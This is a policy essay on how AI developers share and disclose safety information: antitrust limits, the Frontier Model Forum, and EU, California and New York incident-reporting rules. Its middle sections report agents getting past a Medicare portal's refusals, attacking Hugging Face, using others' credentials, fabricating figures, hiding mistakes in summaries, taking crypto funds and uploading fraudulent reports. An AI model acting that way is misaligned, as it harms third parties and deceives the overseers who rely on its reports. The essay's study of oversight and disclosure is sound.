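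Standard theory allows an equilibrium in which the voter takes silence as a sign that one particular challenger is better, so staying silent doesn't help the incumbent. Gieczewski and Titova reject this equilibrium because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is better. A coalition of developers that knows whether the danger lies in cyberattacks or biology, and wants neither restricted, could make the same argument about its own silence. A regulator that would rather allow both than restrict the wrong one would then learn nothing.

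### The case for cooperation

Agreements between developers can serve purposes other than silence, and most public proposals are about safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of cooperation, including testing each other's models, exchanging reports of incidents and near misses, sharing computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Cooperation can let companies slow down without losing ground to each other, and it can help them find each other's blind spots and avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

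OpenAI and Anthropic tried the first of these in 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and both published their findings. Such an exchange could help a regulator a great deal, because it gives each company evidence about specific dangers in its rival's models, which rivals usually lack. The regulator loses this benefit if the companies agree to keep bad results between themselves. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared the competition authorities.

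Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a more ambitious proposal. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of the most capable models until safety research catches up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day. Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, for example on computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. International coordination would come last. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators may be the most useful part of the plan for the regulator if they are allowed to report what they find, because they would know the facts but not belong to the coalition.

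Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a legal basis for such cooperation. The model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms write and enforce binding rules for their own industry under the supervision of a government agency. Congress would require the leading AI developers to join a similar body, which could demand tests and suspend a model whose developer broke the rules. Company researchers would help write the standards, so the body would have information that a government agency finds hard to get. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA in July 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

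Such a body would pool knowledge well, but it would also be a coalition created by law, and the supervising agency might hear only its agreed position. Thomas points out that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms while an AI body might have a dozen, and argues that the agency could watch so few members closely. But a small group can also withhold information more easily. In finance, for example, the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994 involved Nasdaq dealers who avoided certain price steps and so kept their profit margins wide. Thomas acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power, and proposes independent directors and strong protection for whistle-blowers. The agency should probably also receive members' raw test results, so that it doesn't depend on the body's summary.

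### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output. Holland & Knight conclude that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production.

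The legal risk therefore depends on how companies arrange a pause. Felstead examines four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. A developer that pauses on its own runs little risk, because there is no agreement. Developers that contract with each other to pause whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability run a considerable risk. If they make separate contracts with the same outside auditor, who tells them all when to pause, they have a better argument that the rule of reason should apply. A pause that the law requires doesn't violate antitrust law.

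Sharing technical information carries much less legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likens exchanges about threats and weaknesses to the cybersecurity exchanges that the authorities approved in 2014, and contrasts them with discussions of release dates, training investment or the pace of development. This distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a warning that a rival's next model can attack power grids also reveals that the model exists and what it can do.

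Officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, meaning that the combination could protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel assembled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the authorities to publish guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

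The companies have not all asked for the same thing. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* (Asianet Newsable) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. The same article describes a narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026.

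Guidance would offer only partial protection, because private parties can sue too. Six days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to slow development. In *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, Hetzscholdt (2026) says the hardest part of the case will be showing that such a recent pact has already harmed consumers.

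For a regulator that wants information, antitrust law may discourage the wrong agreements. Companies that agree to slow down risk breaking it, even though a joint slowdown could reduce the danger. But American courts generally protect companies that petition the government together, even when they hope to gain an advantage over competitors, so antitrust law may do little to stop developers from agreeing on a reassuring joint statement to a regulator.

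### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The leading developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's safeguards);
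- attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous behaviour.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The exchange is confidential, and the Forum says the exchange protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies next, and to set up further channels with governments and others "as needed".

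Governments are therefore not part of the core exchange, although individual developers may brief them. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes these briefings as voluntary and possibly informal, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. It treats incident reporting, in which companies inform an authority after something has gone wrong, as a separate activity. The update gives no figures for how much information members share or how serious the information is, so outsiders can't tell whether members have found a common danger and are keeping it to themselves, or have found none.

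A regulator could require developers to send it every warning they send to a rival. This would prevent a coalition from pooling its knowledge in private, but its members might stop warning each other, just as a duty to disclose can stop developers from testing. Legal protection for developers who share information may work better. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats with each other or with the federal government. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the law expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it, and that the House has passed an extension to 2035.

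The regulator could also give developers a reason to include it in the exchange by contributing information of its own. Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, study rival suppliers that each know something about future demand and can pool it through a platform. Two suppliers never share if the platform has no information of its own, even if it blurs their reports to protect them, but they do share if it adds a sufficiently accurate forecast. With more suppliers, giving the pooled forecast only to those that contribute can be enough to get them to share.

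Safety warnings differ from demand forecasts because a developer may want its rivals to avoid a disaster that would harm everyone. But a government has intelligence about foreign hackers that developers can't get elsewhere. It could limit this intelligence to companies that share their own findings with the regulator, which would give them a reason to share without payment.

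## What do AI developers disclose today?

Reporting laws in force in December 2026 impose duties on developers, mostly backed by fines, and offer no intelligence or other benefit in return for candour. The duties apply mainly to events that have already done serious harm. Much of what the public learned in 2026 about AI agents breaking into other people's systems came from developers that had no clear legal duty to publish it. They often published it months late, and sometimes only after outsiders had noticed.

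### The reporting duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious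 harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report deaths or injuries that result from theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

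New York's RAISE Act takes effect only on January 1, 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely but gives large developers less time.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Reports go to | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
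| Deadline | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Protection for employees | EU whistle-blower directive | Special protection for safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | General state law only |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

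The fines differ enormously. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million.

It is less clear what American developers must disclose to the federal government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's new framework for reviewing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model caused before its release. The White House planned to keep the framework secret, and the companies it had consulted were relying largely on memory for what it said. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. None of the four layers includes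 a report to the government, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach corporate "self-policing".

Ten days later, the White House's new AI task force declared that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models, as a matter of national security (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The declaration followed Anthropic's disclosure to the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. The task force named no penalty or means of enforcement. A developer that ignores the declaration risks displeasing the government, which may still matter to a company that wants a quick review of its next model.

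### How much of this is cheap talk?

Most of these laws require both statements that nobody can check and evidence that somebody could. California's large developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they assess the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which is mostly opinion. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company can usually find a reasonable person who holds a reassuring opinion. The summaries are therefore close to cheap talk, except that a violation can bring a small fine. The White House accord is even closer to cheap talk, and will be until the outside auditors report to somebody other than the companies.

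Reports of incidents are easier to check, because a death or a power cut leaves witnesses and records outside the company. Test results that developers publish with a new model are also easier to check if outsiders can repeat the tests. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a company that responds with incorrect or misleading information. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power to inspect models.

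Under each of these laws, an authority can't easily check a developer's decision that it has nothing to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, sets out a procedure in which staff investigate a possible incident, analyse whether it meets the legal criteria, and notify the authorities if they determine that it does. If they decide that it doesn't, the regulator receives no report and can't tell whether the company ruled out a possible incident or nothing happened.

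### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal rejected some of its requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and retrieved both public and non-public data.

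The direct harm was small. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about how the government found out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
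|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials hear of it | 92 |
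| September 24 | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI had sent its email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable too. But Australia had not detected the intrusion itself, and the government might never have known about it without OpenAI's email. Jose and Thomas (2026) write in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the official investigation would also examine why Australia had not detected it.

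### What the definitions leave out

If the breach had been a critical safety incident under California law, OpenAI would have had to report it to state officials within 15 days of discovering it. Counting from August 12, the deadline would have been August 27, two weeks before the email to Australia.

But the breach almost certainly fell outside the definition. Nobody died or was injured, and SB 53 counts a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight only if it leads to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The clause on deception doesn't fit either, because it covers models that subvert their own developer's controls, and this agent got around those of an Australian government agency.

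The European definition is broader but leads to much the same answer. Aggregate statistics aren't personal data, and the intrusion disrupted no infrastructure. The closest match is the code of practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks, but it would be hard to call a break-in at an old statistics website serious in that sense. It is also doubtful that the rules cover an unreleased model in an internal test. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the danger is that a model escapes oversight. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, although it plans one for 2027. Its criminal law prohibits computer intrusions, and a task force is examining whether OpenAI broke it, but that prohibition does not by itself require anyone to report an intrusion.

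So the law did not clearly require anything of OpenAI, even though this was just the kind of event a regulator would want to know about. An agent met a refusal, looked for a way around it and found one. It did little damage because of what happened to be behind the barrier. The reporting laws cover harm that has occurred, but the regulator in the running example needs to estimate the risk level r before serious harm occurs. If one intrusion in 1,000 causes enough damage to be reportable, a developer whose agents break into 20 systems has a 98% chance of having nothing to report. Kolt and colleagues included near misses in their 2024 list of useful disclosures, but the Californian and European definitions mostly leave them out.

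If a lower threshold required developers to report every unauthorised action by every agent, officials would have to find the important cases among thousands of trivial ones. A narrower definition based on conduct might cover any case in which a model gains access to an outside system after that system has refused it, whatever the damage. The Medicare breach and another case that OpenAI published in October would both qualify.

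### Nineteen published cases

Until September 2026, OpenAI used its own definitions to decide what to disclose. It distinguished security breaches from "misalignment", meaning behaviour that the developer didn't intend or authorise. When its agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July, the attack compromised the security of both companies, so OpenAI followed the usual procedure for security incidents and announced it the next day. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI classed the takeover of the German wiki as misalignment. In a statement that Engadget published, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in technical publications.

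After Reuters revealed the wiki episode in early September, OpenAI promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach. It published a framework in mid-September. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee can now flag a case and ask for its publication, though technical staff make the decision. OpenAI will also publish cases before it has fully solved the problem. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it had often waited to report several cases together.

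Six cases came with the framework. In one, a model that couldn't find some earnings figures used someone else's access key without permission, then invented the figures and presented them as genuine. In another, models in training altered the summaries they used to continue their work, in order to hide mistakes from the user.

By October 16, OpenAI had disclosed 19 rogue AI incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them occurred in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. In its written reasoning, the model questioned several times whether this was ethical. The automated system that graded its work didn't consistently mark the behaviour as wrong, so training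 may have rewarded it.

These reports offer far more evidence than an assurance that a model is safe, including dates, quotations from the models' reasoning, and admissions that embarrass the company. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's warning that the first six were not a full account of known cases and didn't reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers. Outsiders can't use the reports to calculate how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. They also can't compare OpenAI with its rivals by counting incidents, because a company that looks harder and publishes more will appear more dangerous. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed cases of their own agents reaching outside systems, but each company decides for itself what to include.

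Two published cases bear on the release decision of June 2026. On June 26, the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family took money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September, so it couldn't have told officials while they were deciding on the wider release. The case of the altered summaries also involved the GPT-5.6 series. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates its discovery to July 9, the day the wider rollout was due to start. The public learned of it in September. What OpenAI told the government in July, if anything, isn't public.

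### Innocent and strategic delay

In the Medicare case, 92 days passed before senior Australian officials heard of the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed it, at least 29 passed between OpenAI's discovery and the email, and the other nine passed within the Australian government.

The first delay looks mostly innocent, because OpenAI could not conceal a breach it had not yet found. It discovered the breach in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. It had not been monitoring all of this activity at the time. In October it said it had since extended monitoring to all such runs and cut models off from the live internet during training and testing. A critic could reply that a company that gives agents internet access should monitor them from the start, but that would be a complaint about negligence rather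 than concealment.

The month between discovery and notification is harder to explain. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts". Some of that work was surely necessary, since Services Australia took until September 15 to confirm the flaw even though OpenAI's email had told it where to look. A company reviewing billions of runs would also have had many cases to investigate at once. OpenAI's choice of mailbox has an innocent explanation too, since security researchers routinely report flaws through such addresses. A public announcement before the portal was repaired could have helped other attackers.

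OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a new flagship model on the market. It announced the attack on Hugging Face within a day, and Hugging Face would probably have found out anyway. It took at least four weeks to email the Australian government, which hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI has acknowledged several other incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software. This pattern is consistent with a company that discloses incidents when it is likely to be found out, but also with one that reacts fastest to the most serious attacks, since the Hugging Face attack was the more serious of the two.

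If poor procedures caused the earlier delays, disclosure should have been faster after September, under the new framework. The most recent of the 19 cases, in which a model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, happened on October 6 and was public by October 16. This is only weak evidence for that innocent explanation, because a minor failure during a test is easy to admit.

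To tell late discovery from late reporting, a regulator needs to know when the developer discovered the incident. Deadlines that run from discovery depend on this date, but it exists only in the company's internal records. These deadlines also favour developers that rarely check for incidents. Under California's rule, a developer that checks its agents' activity every day must report a qualifying incident within about 16 days of its occurrence, while one that checks every 90 days may take up to 105 days. A law could address both problems by also requiring developers to review their logs at fixed intervals and keep a dated record of each case that staff flag, including those the company decides not to report.

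### What listed companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also describe their material risks in regular filings, and can be held liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these filings cover the harm that AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk, and checked the models' labels against a human's.

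Filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In 44.5% of these, the company disclosed the type of risk both before the incident and in its next filing. In another 5.2%, it disclosed the risk only afterwards. In half of all cases, the type of risk appeared in neither filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

These figures overstate how much the companies disclose, because the test is easy to pass. A filing counts as disclosing a risk if it mentions the right type, and almost half of the valid matches the researchers examined relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. With broader categories of risk, the share that appeared in neither filing falls from 50% to 42%, and it falls to 26% if any mention of AI harm counts.

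Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to elections. This follows from the legal test, under which a risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Harm to third parties counts only if it is likely to lead to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company. The filings therefore leave out much of the harm that the developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' analysis ignores when deciding whether to release a system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that authorities could make such harms material by holding companies accountable for them, which would reintroduce monetary transfers.

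Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 annual reports, policy documents and other publications from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They found that 32% of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk, and they estimate that 62% (±8 percentage points) of the top 1,000 acknowledged none. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment. Companies in the sample hardly ever mentioned dangerous capabilities, which experts in a companion survey had ranked among the most severe risks.

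The study measures what companies publish about risks more than how safe they are, since a company may manage a risk well without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the incidents of that summer. They chose companies by stock market value, which excluded several leading developers that are not publicly traded.

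More companies mention AI risks each year, but few give specifics. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify AI-related passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. The share of reports that mention an AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what they call substantive disclosure, which describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls or targets. A typical uninformative statement is that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business. Only seven of the 9,821 reports described actual harm from AI.

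The upward trend is more reliable than the breakdown by type of risk. When Jaworski and Sutton checked the classifier on 474 passages, it found 97% of those that mentioned a risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged did mention one. It agreed with the human reader much less often about which type of risk a passage described. Because only one person labelled the passages, the check could not measure how often two readers would agree. Coverage of small companies was also patchy.

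Readers can't learn about a company's risk from a warning that every company gives regardless of its risk, just as they learn nothing when cheap talk breaks down and all developers send the same message. This has happened with cybersecurity. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that companies' warnings about cyber risk were associated with later breaches, but that the association weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks and state which measures address each one. That would help, because readers would notice a blank entry beside a named risk more easily than a missing paragraph.

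### Which model did the tests describe?

Developers publish much more than ordinary companies do, including test results for each major model. Those results are useful to a regulator only if customers use the same model that the developer tested. Developers can change a model after release by training it further, rewriting its standing instructions, adjusting its safety filters or sending some requests to a different version.

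*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could follow such changes at nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and at seven companies that host other developers' models. It scored each developer on up to 29 questions about topics such as version numbers, records of changes and safety documents. The average score was 44% of the available points. OpenAI got 23 out of 37 and Meta got 8.

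Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, and all nine gave their models dated or numbered versions. But none published enough for an outsider to trace a model's answer to the safety evaluation of the exact version that produced it, partly because some names stay the same when the model behind them changes. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model several times. Only two developers published a central list of which version each such name currently refers to. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outsiders from running their own tests.

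None of this proves that any developer secretly made a model more dangerous. Abraham and Bucknall used only public documents and ordinary access, so they measured what outsiders can verify, and a regulator may be able to see more. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The finding still matters for the theory of evidence, because a genuine test result is no longer proof about the current model if the developer can change that model unnoticed. A developer could exploit this by submitting a cautious version for testing and loosening its filters a month later.

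Requiring a new evaluation after every change would be impractical, since developers adjust their systems constantly. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a new evaluation be triggered by a gain in capability, a measurable shift in behaviour, or the replacement of an important component such as a safety filter. Shifts in behaviour are the easiest of these for outsiders to monitor, because they can put the same questions to a model every week and compare the answers. Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

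### What regulators hear in private

All these studies rely on public documents, but much of the reporting that the law requires is confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records law. The AI Office must protect the trade secrets it receives. OpenAI briefed American officials on GPT-5.6 Sol before the public had heard of it. Regulators may therefore know much more than has been published, and the 49.7% in Allmendinger and colleagues' study does not show that they are unaware of the rest.

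Governments may not be well informed either. The Australian government had the most direct interest in the Medicare breach but knew nothing of it for 83 days. California may provide the first systematic figures. From January 2027, its emergency office must publish an annual summary of the incidents that developers report, with the names removed. If the summary shows very few, readers will have to work out whether few incidents occurred or few met the definition.
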